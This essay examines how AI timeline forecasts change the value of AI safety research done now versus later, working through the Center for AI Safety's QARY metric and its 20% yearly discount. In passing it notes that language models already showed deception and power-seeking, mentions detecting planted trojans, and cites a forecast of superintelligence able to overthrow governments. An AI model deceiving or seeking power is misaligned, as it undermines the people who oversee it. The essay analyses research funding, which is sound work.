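# How AI timelines change the value of AI safety research done now versus later

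## Research-years, AI timelines and the problem of dates

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes training systems to do what their developers want, testing whether they do, and limiting the damage when they don't. Funders can measure this work in research-years, where one research-year is a year of full-time work by one researcher. But the value of a research-year depends on when the work is done. A funder with money for one research-year can buy it now or in five years, at the end of 2031. By then, AI may have changed the world so much that safety research can no longer affect the outcome. Or the researcher may have much better systems to study and much better tools. To choose, the funder needs an exchange rate, which is the number of research-years in 2031 that are worth one today.

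A funder usually makes this choice indirectly, for example by deciding between a workshop for people who already do machine-learning research and a club for undergraduates who might do some in the 2030s.

### Counting research

In 2023 evaluators working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and helps others enter the field, built cost-effectiveness models for this kind of comparison. Their unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

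Three weights convert everyone else's work into this unit, and each is a rate at which the evaluator would trade one hour of labour for another. The researcher-type weight compares an hour from, say, a PhD student with an hour from a research scientist. The ability weight compares the researcher with an average one, and the relevance weight compares the topic with adversarial robustness. For example, with invented numbers, if a PhD student's hour counts for half of a research scientist's, the student has twice the average ability and the topic is three times as relevant as adversarial robustness, a year of the student's work equals 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 QARYs.

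The definition also gives less weight to work from before a researcher's peak. The evaluators multiply future work by the probability that the person is still in AI, and by default they discount later work by 20% a year. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with the programme minus the number without it. On these assumptions, a $110,000 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had an estimated benefit of 360 QARYs, and a $350,000 student group had one of 50. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) separately evaluates the workshop and two other programmes for working researchers.

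The Center for AI Safety avoided estimating directly by how many hundredths of a percentage point a workshop lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, because such estimates require strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. Evaluators can more easily gather data on how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study, and can do so soon enough to change the programme. But research-years are a narrow unit. They exclude the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, and the relevance weights reflect one organisation's view of which topics matter.

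The date adjustment also brings back part of the problem that the unit was supposed to avoid. Ability and researcher type describe a person, but whether a year of work in 2031 is worth half as much as one today, or twice as much, depends on what happens in AI in the meantime and on how research affects the result. An evaluator can set a date adjustment without estimating the absolute size of the risk reduction, but still has to estimate how it changes from year to year.

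### Timelines

In AI forecasting, "timelines" means a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level of capability. *Broad Timelines*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in March 2026, gives a distribution for transformative AI. Ord loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of arrival before spring 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2126. Ord puts the chance of arrival within the next five years at about 20%.

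Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold a distribution of roughly this shape, with an early peak and a long tail to the right. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and most of them have wide distributions. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's distribution at that time peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. This distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. A planner who used only the median would ignore both the chance that such AI arrives before 2029 and the nearly equal chance that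 it arrives after 2036.

Forecasts have changed a lot since March. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, tracks a lower milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported at the start of April that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The August forecasts also show how little a median conveys. Eli Lifland, who shares a model and a blog with Kokotajlo, had a median of January 2030, a little over two years after Kokotajlo's, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

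Then in November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

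Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines have usually doubted the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because progress in other domains may need data that is slow to collect. It seems right that the METR estimate should not change the mind of anyone who held that doubt. How much this matters to a funder depends on the research. Some safety work has to be ready before AI takes over AI research, and the November evidence is fully relevant to that work. Other work stays useful until AI can do nearly everything, which could be much later.

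Other forecasters use thresholds of their own:

- Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave about 25% in spring 2026 for full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had nearly doubled the estimate for the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little below 30%.
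- Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind debated Kokotajlo on 27 November. As Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, sums it up, Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.
- Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives one chance in three that on the current course there will be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
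- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecasts "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* has Legg at 50% by 2028, with the full range of human cognition three to six years after minimal AGI.
- Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities in two to three years, as reported by Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

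Some of this disagreement is only about definitions. Legg's 50% and Erdil's 20% could both be right, since an agent that does what most people can do is much less capable than one that beats every expert. Erdil and Kokotajlo, however, disagree on substance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best track records on geopolitical questions) expected the slowest progress, while AI experts were closer but still too slow. Heads of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. These results are a reason to shift a distribution like Ord's somewhat earlier, but a weaker reason to cut off its late tail, because Todd scored short-range predictions about capabilities and nobody has a track record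 on transformative AI.

### The date weight

The exchange rate in the funder's problem has a simple form. Let V(t) be the expected improvement in the outcome from one extra research-year done t years from now. The date weight is

w(t) = V(t) / V(0),

the value of a research-year at that date relative to the same research-year today. "The same" holds the person and the hours fixed and lets everything around them change: the AI systems they can study, their tools, the number of their colleagues, the time left. If w(5) = 0.4, the funder needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 research-years in 2031 to match one now. Nothing stops the weight from rising above 1.

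AI timelines affect V(t) because it is an average over possible arrival dates. Suppose AI arrives in either 2029 or 2040, with equal probability, and a research-year today is worth 1 unit in both cases. A research-year in 2031 is worth nothing if AI arrived in 2029, but 1.5 units if AI arrives in 2040, because researchers understand the problem better by 2031. The weight on a research-year in 2031 is then w(5) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. A funder who planned only for 2029 would set this weight at 0, and one who planned only for 2040 would set it at 1.5. If the chance of 2029 falls to 25%, the weight rises to 1.125, and a research-year in 2031 is worth more than one today. These figures are made up, but real forecasts differ by more than that.

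Giving later research less weight does not require pure time preference, the economists' term for giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later, or people less weight because they live later. A funder with no pure time preference, who cares about people in 2130 as much as people today, can still set w(5) far below 1, because research in 2027 and research in 2031 are two attempts to influence the same event, and the earlier attempt may have the better chance.

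Interest lets a funder who waits buy more research. If a research-year costs $200,000 in both 2026 and 2031 and savings grow by 5% a year, a funder who saves $200,000 in 2026 will have about $255,000 in 2031, enough for 1.28 research-years. Waiting is then better if the date weight w(5) is above 1/1.28, or about 0.78. Changing the interest rate changes this threshold but not the date weight.

### Three dates that people run together

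Arguments about whether to do AI safety research now or later tend to mix up when researchers do the work, when somebody uses the results, and which arrival date for AI they have in mind.

The payoff lag, the time between doing research and using it, can be long. Ord puts it at about five years for a book, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and the book then takes another year or more to have much influence. A book begun at the start of 2027 might therefore start to matter in the same month as a quick experiment run at the end of 2031, so starting the book five years earlier would not make it any more likely to come in time.

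Researchers choose which arrival date to plan for separately from when to do the work. In 2027, one person could test safeguards for the models that companies will train next, which helps most if AI arrives soon. Another could try to found a new research field, which is more useful if AI arrives later. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, but Dafoe's effort would have come to little if AI had arrived in 2018. Strictly speaking, each kind of work has its own date weight. A forecaster with short timelines may well conclude that research should happen sooner, but that does not mean every kind of early research becomes more valuable.

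Training programmes also require separating the date of payment from the date of the research. The Center for AI Safety estimates that undergraduates about to enter their third year will finish a PhD in roughly eight years. Money that a funder spends on them today therefore buys research-years in the mid-2030s, and those years should be weighted as mid-2030s research.

### What moves the weight

Several effects reduce the weight of later research. Every year of waiting raises the chance that AI arrives before anyone can use the results. More people will probably be working on the same problems later, so one more research-year adds less. Early researchers train others and set the direction of a young field, so starting later loses some of that growth. If AI systems can do most safety research themselves by 2031, a human research-year then may add very little.

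Other effects raise the relative weight of a later research-year. Early research may concern a kind of AI that nobody builds any more, while later researchers can study the systems that pose the danger. AI tools may let one person do in a year what now takes several research-years. If cheap AI labour can redo today's work in a few weeks shortly before the deadline, that work may be worth less now, which also raises the relative weight of later research. Leverage, meaning how much a given effort improves the outcome if AI arrives at a particular date, can raise or lower that weight.

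## A fixed yearly discount on research

The simplest way to fill in the date weight is to assume that it falls by the same percentage every year, and this is what the Center for AI Safety did in its 2023 cost-effectiveness models. Its research discount rate, d, is the percentage of value that a research-year loses if it starts next year instead of today. After t years the date weight is

w(t) = (1 − d)^t.

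*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* uses the same form of discount for a donor deciding how fast to spend a fortune. An action that produces 1 unit of good this year counts for 1 − δ units next year, where δ is the donor's discount rate. The Center applies its rate only to research labour.

The default is d = 20%. A negative rate means that later research is worth more.

| Years from now | d = 30% | d = 20% | d = 0% | d = −20% |
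|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1 | 6.19 |

The eight-year row is the relevant one for undergraduates who go on to a PhD. At the default discount rate of 20%, a funder needs about 6 research-years in eight years' time to match one today (1/0.168). At 30%, the funder needs about 17. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year needs only 0.23. A person who expects a 20% yearly loss and one who expects a 20% yearly gain therefore disagree by a factor of about 26 on what a future PhD's work is worth.

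The discount also greatly reduces the value of a career. Ten consecutive research-years starting now count for 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = (1 − 0.8^10)/0.2, or about 4.5 years of research done now. Even a career that never ended would count for only 5. Delaying the start of a career by three years multiplies the total by 0.8^3 = 0.51, which roughly halves it.

The Center's models discount continuously, within each year as well as between years, and this makes the totals slightly lower. Ten years come to 4.0, and even a research-year that starts today counts for just under 0.9. For each participant, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the formula

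QARYs = researcher type × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × date weight × chance of still being in AI) dt,

with the integral running over 60 years. The Center introduces it with a toy programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts research in two years and continues until year 60. With no discount, the benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs. The toy version stops there, but adding the 20% rate is easy: each student's 58 years shrink to 2.9, and the programme's benefit falls to about 0.6 QARYs.

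### Where the 20% comes from

The Center argues that subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so someone who joins early joins a much smaller group. An extra person in a field of 3 is harder to replace than one in a field of 300, and has far more influence on the field's direction. The Center's example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. The Center thinks this field might plausibly have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had begun one year earlier. It considers these effects strong enough to make even a 30% yearly discount plausible, and adds that shorter timelines would raise the rate further.

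The crowding half of this argument is easy to turn into a formula. Suppose that an extra researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. If the field grows by a fraction g each year, the date weight after one year is 1/(1 + g), and therefore

d = g/(1 + g).

A 20% rate corresponds to growth of 25% a year, and a 30% rate to growth of about 43%.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a career calculator by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, includes two estimates of actual growth. A September 2025 count by Stephen McAleese found about 600 people in technical AI safety and growth of about 21% a year, which implies d = 17%. MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, estimates that deployed research talent grows 25% a year, which implies d = 20%, the Center's default. The match is only weak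 evidence, because the student used an AI model to find sources and has since warned that some of the numbers are probably wrong. Still, growth at this pace supports a discount near 20%, not 30%. The difference would have to come from influence over the field's direction, which nobody has measured, or from timelines.

The interpretability example is weaker than the crowding argument because it assumes that starting a field a year earlier makes all its later growth happen a year earlier. This could be true if a field grows mainly because its members train and attract new ones. But if interpretability grew because language models became interesting enough to study, or because funding became available, an earlier start might have added very few people.

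### The case for a lower rate

The Center acknowledges that its rate isn't a consensus view. Others might argue that the most valuable safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts, which only later researchers will have. On that view the rate should be much lower, and perhaps negative.

The Center replies that current systems are already similar enough to the ones that matter. In 2023 it seemed increasingly likely that developers would build AGI (artificial general intelligence) from deep learning systems, particularly large language models. Those models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking. The Center expected much of the work on honesty, transparency and tests for dangerous capabilities to carry over to later systems. It expected work on benchmarks and evaluations to remain useful even if the basic design of AI systems changed.

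The Center also conceded part of the objection. It expected research on deception and power-seeking to become more relevant once developers had established agents built on language models. Companies now use such agents for much of their own software work. By the Center's reasoning, a year of research on power-seeking should therefore be more relevant in 2026 than in 2023, and the people who wanted to wait were partly right about that topic.

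The reply doesn't quantify this gain. If relevance rises by a fraction r each year while the field grows by g, the yearly discount factor is (1 + r)/(1 + g). With 25% growth, a 10% yearly increase in relevance lowers the discount rate from 20% to 12%, and a 25% increase lowers it to zero. The Center shows that today's research is useful, but to establish a rate of 20% it would also have to show that usefulness rises slowly compared with the number of researchers.

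### Which programmes the rate favours

The Center compared three programmes for working researchers with four for students. The first three were a social event and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, and a prize for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model. The student programmes were:

- stipends for undergraduate research;
- a group at a top university, which PhD students also attend;
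- MLSS, a summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates, which the Center has discontinued;
- the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with scholarships for selected high-school students.

The table gives the estimated QARYs per million dollars for each, before and after the Center adjusts for when the research is done, how productive the researcher is at each career stage, and how likely they are to leave AI.

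| Programme | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 394,000 | 29,000 | 14× |
| NeurIPS workshop | 47,000 | 3,300 | 14× |
| Trojan detection prize | 5,500 | 390 | 14× |
| Undergraduate stipends | 18,000 | 340 | about 50× |
| Student group | 2,800 | 140 | 20× |
| MLSS | 1,000 | 19 | about 50× |
| Atlas Fellowship | 340 | 4.7 | about 70× |

Discounting alone can produce falls of about this size. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a 60-year career starting today counts as 4.5 years, a 13-fold fall. If the career starts in eight years, its 52 years count as 0.75 years, a 69-fold fall. Atlas loses most because its participants are still at school. Among the student programmes, the student group loses least because some of its members are already doing PhDs.

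The discount rate never changes the order of the three professional programmes, since they all affect research that starts immediately. It rarely changes the order of the four student programmes either. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. At the default rate of 20% it is well behind the stipends, so it must overtake them at some higher rate.

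The ranking between the two groups depends much more on the discount rate. At 20%, the trojan prize narrowly beats the student stipends, 390 to 340. The stipends were ahead by more than three to one before the adjustments, and a lower rate favors them, so the order probably reverses just below 20%. A funder who thinks 15% is right would very likely pick the stipends.

The social, by contrast, leads the stipends by about 22 to 1 even before discounting, and differences in productivity or in the chance of leaving AI are unlikely to close a gap that large. The stipends can therefore beat it only at a clearly negative discount rate. The Center finds that the stipends do best of all the programmes when the rate is low enough.

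That last result has little bearing on real programmes, though. At d = −20%, a research-year 60 years from now has a weight of about 56,000. Leaving aside productivity and the chance of quitting, 84% of the value of a 60-year career would fall in its last ten years, or after 2073 for someone who started in 2023. Safety research may gain 20% a year in value for some time as AI systems improve, but nobody who expects transformative AI this century should expect those gains to continue until the 2080s.

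The ranking also depends on inputs that are less reliable than the discount rate. To estimate how a professional programme changed what people worked on, the Center asked practitioners for their beliefs and then adjusted the answers for consistency, which it says isn't a robust method. The estimated impact can differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible views about which topics are relevant. The social was also a small event that cost only $5,200, and a funder with a million dollars couldn't expect the same return from each of 190 such events.

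### Did later evaluators keep the rate?

The consultancy Arb Research evaluated AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who otherwise would not have, at roughly $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. The evaluation counted new researchers without applying a yearly discount, so one who starts in 2024 counts the same as one who starts in 2030.

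The discount came up again in the discussion below the assessment, where a first attempt to convert the result into the Center's unit assumed 10 QARYs per new researcher at $30,000 each, or 333 QARYs per million dollars. A reader replied that 10 was impossible at a 20% rate, since even an endless career adds up to 5. The revised estimate used 4.5 instead of 10, assumed that only half of the new researchers would become research scientists, and assigned no value to the engineers. This gave about 75 QARYs per million dollars. Newcomers also take time to get started, and at a 20% rate a three-year delay would halve the figure to about 38. The discount rate accounts for a factor of more than four in the ninefold reduction.

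The 2026 career calculator handles dates in a completely different way. It counts quality-adjusted researcher-years up to the arrival of AGI and nothing afterwards, with no yearly discount before that date. Someone who graduates in May 2029 and faces a cut-off around the start of 2033 gets 3.6 working years. New researchers are less productive, so the first two years count at 0.3 and the rest at 0.7, for a total of about 1.7. (The student attributed the 2033 date to a January 2026 forecast by the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that no such forecast exists.)

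With a 20% yearly discount instead of the cut-off, the same person's whole career comes to about 1.4. That is close to the total under the cut-off, but about three-fifths of the 1.4 comes from work after the start of 2033, which the calculator counts as zero. A four-year delay removes the career's entire value under the cut-off, but leaves about 40% of it under the fixed rate.

Most training programmes publish neither kind of figure. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 of them and found mainly placement rates and participant surveys. None had published a comparison group, and only one had published its full cost per outcome. Without a comparison group, an evaluator can't tell how many research-years a programme added, let alone when they will occur. According to a reply from MATS below the audit, Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, has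 studied the impact of MATS in detail but hasn't published the results. Coefficient Giving may well weight research by date privately. A reader of the Center's student evaluation asked whether the Center still relied on this approach, but got no reply there.

This leaves a gap in the evidence that matters most for programmes meant to speed up entry into research. MATS gives its main goal as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't claim that they would never have got there otherwise. In its alumni survey, 10% of respondents reported that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. If someone with 40 years of research ahead starts six months sooner and retires on the same date, the earlier start adds a little over 1% to the value of their career with no discount, and about 12% with a discount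 of 20% a year. An evaluator therefore can't value MATS's main goal without first choosing how to weight research by its date.

### What a single rate hides

A fixed rate has the advantage that anyone can see it, change it and run the model again. It also keeps preferences consistent over time. A funder who prefers one research-year in 2030 to two in 2034 will still prefer it when 2030 comes. But the formula uses one number to account for many factors.

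The 20% rate combines effects that can change separately. The Center bases it on field growth and then mentions shorter timelines as another reason for discounting, which suggests that the 20% excludes most of the timeline risk. If so, a funder who sees a 10% chance each year that AI makes further research useless should multiply 0.8 by 0.9, giving 0.72 and a discount rate of 28%. If the 20% already includes that risk, this calculation counts it twice. The Center doesn't say which reading is right. This mattered little in 2023, but in the first quarter of 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved by more than a year, and a funder who uses the Center's rate has no clear way to account for such a change.

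Uncertainty about the rate creates a further difficulty, because averaging the possible rates gives a different answer from averaging the weights they imply. If a funder gives even odds to d = 20% and d = −20%, the expected weight of a research-year in eight years is the average of 0.17 and 4.30, or about 2.2. Using the average rate of zero would make it worth exactly one today. The optimistic case dominates the expected weight, and increasingly so at longer delays. The 2.2 is therefore credible only if research could gain value for eight years running, whatever happens to AI in the meantime.

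The same rate also applies to all research. In defending it, the Center distinguishes benchmarks, which should survive a change in how developers build AI, from work on power-seeking, which becomes more relevant as agents improve, but it applies 20% to both. The growth argument also implies different rates. By the formula above, a subfield that doubles every year should have a rate of 50%, and one that grows by 10% a year should have a rate of 9%. Growth in most new subfields will slow from the first pace to something like the second, so the rate should fall over time even for a single topic. Growth of 25% a year could not plausibly last for the model's full 60 years, because it would turn 600 technical researchers into about 390 million.

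A constant rate also implies that the same proportion of value disappears every year, and real timelines don't look like that. If a forecaster gives even odds to AI arriving at the end of 2029 or in 2040, and thinks that nothing else affects the value of research, the date weight should drop from 1 to 0.5 at the end of 2029 and stay there until 2040. A fixed rate of about 21% gives the right weight after three years, but the weight then keeps falling, and by the end of 2035 it is 0.125, a quarter of what it should be. A lower rate of about 7% would give the right weight at the end of 2035, but the weight at the start of 2030 would be 0.8 instead of 0.5.

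## Research that arrives too late

A funder can read part of the date weight directly off a forecast, without choosing a yearly rate. Take a research-year done t years from now, with a payoff lag of k years before anyone uses the results. It can affect the outcome only if the deadline is more than t + k years away. Let T be the number of years until the deadline. If nothing else about the research changes over time, its expected value is proportional to P(T > t + k), the probability that the results come in time. Dividing by the same probability for research done today gives

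w(t) = P(T > t + k) / P(T > k).

For a quick experiment, k is close to zero, and the weight is simply the chance that the deadline hasn't passed by year t.

After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, Ord thought there was no time to write another because the critical moment might be too close. Ord now thinks this argument was weaker than it seemed. Ord calculates that a new book with a five-year lag and a 1 in 5 chance of being too late keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so losing a fifth of its value rarely changes the choice. Ord guesses that if the option that looks best before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it stays best about half the time.

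The 80% compares a book begun now with the same book in a world without a deadline, so it isn't a date weight, which compares a book begun later with one begun now. A book begun in five years would start to matter in ten. Interpolating between Ord's five-year figure and 2038 median gives about a 57% chance that transformative AI takes longer than that. The book's date weight is therefore 0.57/0.80 = 0.71, compared with 0.80 for a quick experiment delayed by the same five years. So a long lag makes a project less valuable whenever it starts, but has a much smaller effect on how much value is lost by delaying it. If the chance of the deadline arriving were the same every year, the lag wouldn't affect the date weight.

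Treating the deadline as a fixed date gives a very different estimate of a researcher's working years than treating it as uncertain. The 2026 career calculator stops counting at the start of 2033, so its May 2029 graduate gets only 3.6 working years. If the start of 2033 is instead the median, and the deadline has the same chance of arriving in each year from 2027 on (about 11%), the graduate can expect about 6.5 working years before the deadline over a 40-year career. Only 2.2 of these fall before 2033, because the deadline may come sooner, and the other 4.3 fall in 2033 or later. The fixed date therefore overstates the early years and leaves out the later ones, which are about two-thirds of the total. The calculator also doesn't apply its cut-off consistently. When it values donations to global health charities, it gives a 71% chance to a scenario in which AGI has not yet arrived and the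 charities work as usual.

### Yearly rates from forecasts

To compare a forecast with the Center for AI Safety's 20%, a funder has to turn it into a yearly rate. Let h be the chance that the deadline arrives in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already. A forecast of probability P within n years corresponds to an average rate of

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years at 25%. The chance of this deadline arriving in any given year of that period, if it hasn't already arrived, is therefore about 11% (1 − 0.75^(1/2.5)). In the following two and a half years, the chance that the deadline is still to come falls from 75% to 50%, so the yearly chance rises to 15% (1 − (0.50/0.75)^(1/2.5)).

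Ord gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is only about 4% a year. The chance then rises to between 6% and 7% a year until the 2038 median, and drops below 2% a year after that because Ord's distribution has a long tail. If AI hasn't arrived by 2040, delaying research by another year will add very little to the risk that the research comes too late.

On both forecasts, then, lateness alone justifies a discount below 20%. Some people expect AI much sooner. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). That works out to a chance of about 30% a year.

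| Forecast (2026) | Milestone | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | 20% within 5 years | 4% |
| Greenblatt, spring | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | 11%, then 15% |
| Clark, May | Full automation of AI research | over 60% by the end of 2028 | about 30% or more |
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | about 20% before 2029 | 10% |
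| Kokotajlo, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | over 50% before 2029 | over 28% |
| AI Futures Project, late 2026 | AI outdoes top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | roughly 35–65% |

The yearly rate changes a lot when forecasters revise their estimates. When Greenblatt nearly doubled the estimate for the end of 2028 in the April essay for Redwood Research, the implied rate rose from about 6% a year to about 12%. Erdil, who expects full automation to take a long time, now has a near-term rate about as high as Greenblatt's was in the spring.

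The date of a milestone in the table can also differ from the date by which safety research must be done. When a reader of *Broad Timelines* asked for a more measurable threshold than "transformative AI", Ord replied that a crisp definition, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs, would still require a second forecast of how that date relates to the date by which somebody must have solved alignment. A funder who uses Clark's rate assumes that safety research stops mattering when AI can do AI research by itself. If safety research stays useful for two years after that, every deadline in the forecast falls two years later and the near-term rate is much lower.

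### Why an early deadline makes research worth more

So far we have counted every research-year that arrives in time equally. But one more year of work should matter less to a problem that will get 100,000 research-years than to one that will get 10,000. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that this favours early work when the deadline is uncertain. If the deadline is soon, only people working today can help, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total than if it is several decades away and many others will have the chance to work on the problem.

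How much larger depends on how quickly returns diminish. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives an answer from ignorance. Suppose a problem takes D research-years to solve, and that anything less achieves nothing. For many research problems nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. The essay's rough test is that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. The simplest distribution of this kind has a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and every doubling between them is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance that R research-years are enough is then

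ln(R/x) / ln(y/x),

which rises with the logarithm of R. Its slope, the extra chance of success from one more research-year, is

1 / (R × ln(y/x)).

With invented limits of 1,000 and 1,000,000 research-years, each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. One more research-year adds about 1 chance in 69,000 if the total is 10,000, and 1 in 690,000 if the total is 100,000. A funder who only wants to compare dates doesn't need to know the limits, because ln(y/x) cancels out and leaves only 1/R.

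R here is total effort: all the research the problem receives before the deadline, including work that other people do later. It therefore depends on when the deadline comes. Write p(T) for the probability of a deadline at T and R(T) for the total effort in that case. A research-year done at t has an expected value proportional to

V(t) = sum of p(T)/R(T) over all deadlines T later than t + k.

If R were the same for every deadline, this would reduce to the lateness formula.

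### An example with three deadlines

Suppose the deadline comes at the end of 2028, 2033 or 2043, and people use research results immediately. The probabilities and totals are invented.

| Deadline | Probability | Total effort (research-years) | Probability ÷ effort (× 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| End of 2033 | 0.3 | 25,000 | 1.2 |
| End of 2043 | 0.4 | 100,000 | 0.4 |

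Research done in 2027 is in time for all three deadlines, so its value is 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 4.6. Research in 2030 misses the first deadline and is worth 1.6. Research in 2035 is worth 0.4. Dividing by 4.6 gives the date weights relative to 2027:

| Year of research | Lateness alone | With diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2035 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The risk of arriving too late, by itself, discounts the value of research by about 11% a year, whether measured up to 2030 or 2035. With diminishing returns included, the discount is 30% a year up to 2030 and averages 26% a year up to 2035, well above the Center's default. About 65% of the value of research done in 2027 comes from the 2028 deadline, which has a 30% chance, and 9% comes from the 2043 deadline, the most likely of the three.

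Cotton-Barratt notes that the right quantity to average is 1/R, where R is total effort, which gives far more weight to the cases where few people have worked on the problem. A planner could easily average total effort first, but that gives an expected total of 50,500 research-years, and 1/50,500 is less than half the correct value for 2027. Ord uses the same arithmetic for later AI labour. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do over a hundred times as much work on a topic, and a 50% chance that they will add nothing, a research-year on it today loses only about half its value.

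### Taking the easy problems

An objection to this dates back at least to 2014, when *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) recommended leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. A reader responded that people who start early in a growing field do a larger fraction of the total work. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20, someone working now does a much larger share in the 10-year case. The reply was that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones, so their own work achieves more but later work achieves less, and the two effects should cancel.

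The objection is correct if the deadline is known. Suppose researchers work through a list of problems from easiest to hardest and will have solved the first 500 by a 2043 deadline. If someone adds a research-year in 2027 and uses it on an easy problem, everyone afterwards starts slightly further down the list, so by 2043 the field has done one research-year of work on problem 501. An extra research-year in 2040 has the same result. Each is worth 1/R(2043), so the date weight stays at 1 until the deadline, when it drops to zero.

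If the deadline might come sooner, the effects no longer cancel. Suppose it comes at the end of 2028. Many easy problems are still unsolved in 2027, and the later researchers who would have solved them never get the chance, so the extra research-year in 2027 lets the field solve more of them before the deadline. The extra research-year in 2040 does nothing. Early research gets its advantage entirely from cases like this, so someone certain of a 2043 deadline would have no reason, on these grounds, to prefer 2027 to 2040.

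The objection also exposes a weakness in the crowding argument for the Center's 20% rate. That argument gave a weight of 1/(1 + g) after one year of growth at rate g. With a known deadline this is wrong, because only the final total matters, whatever the size of the field when somebody joins.

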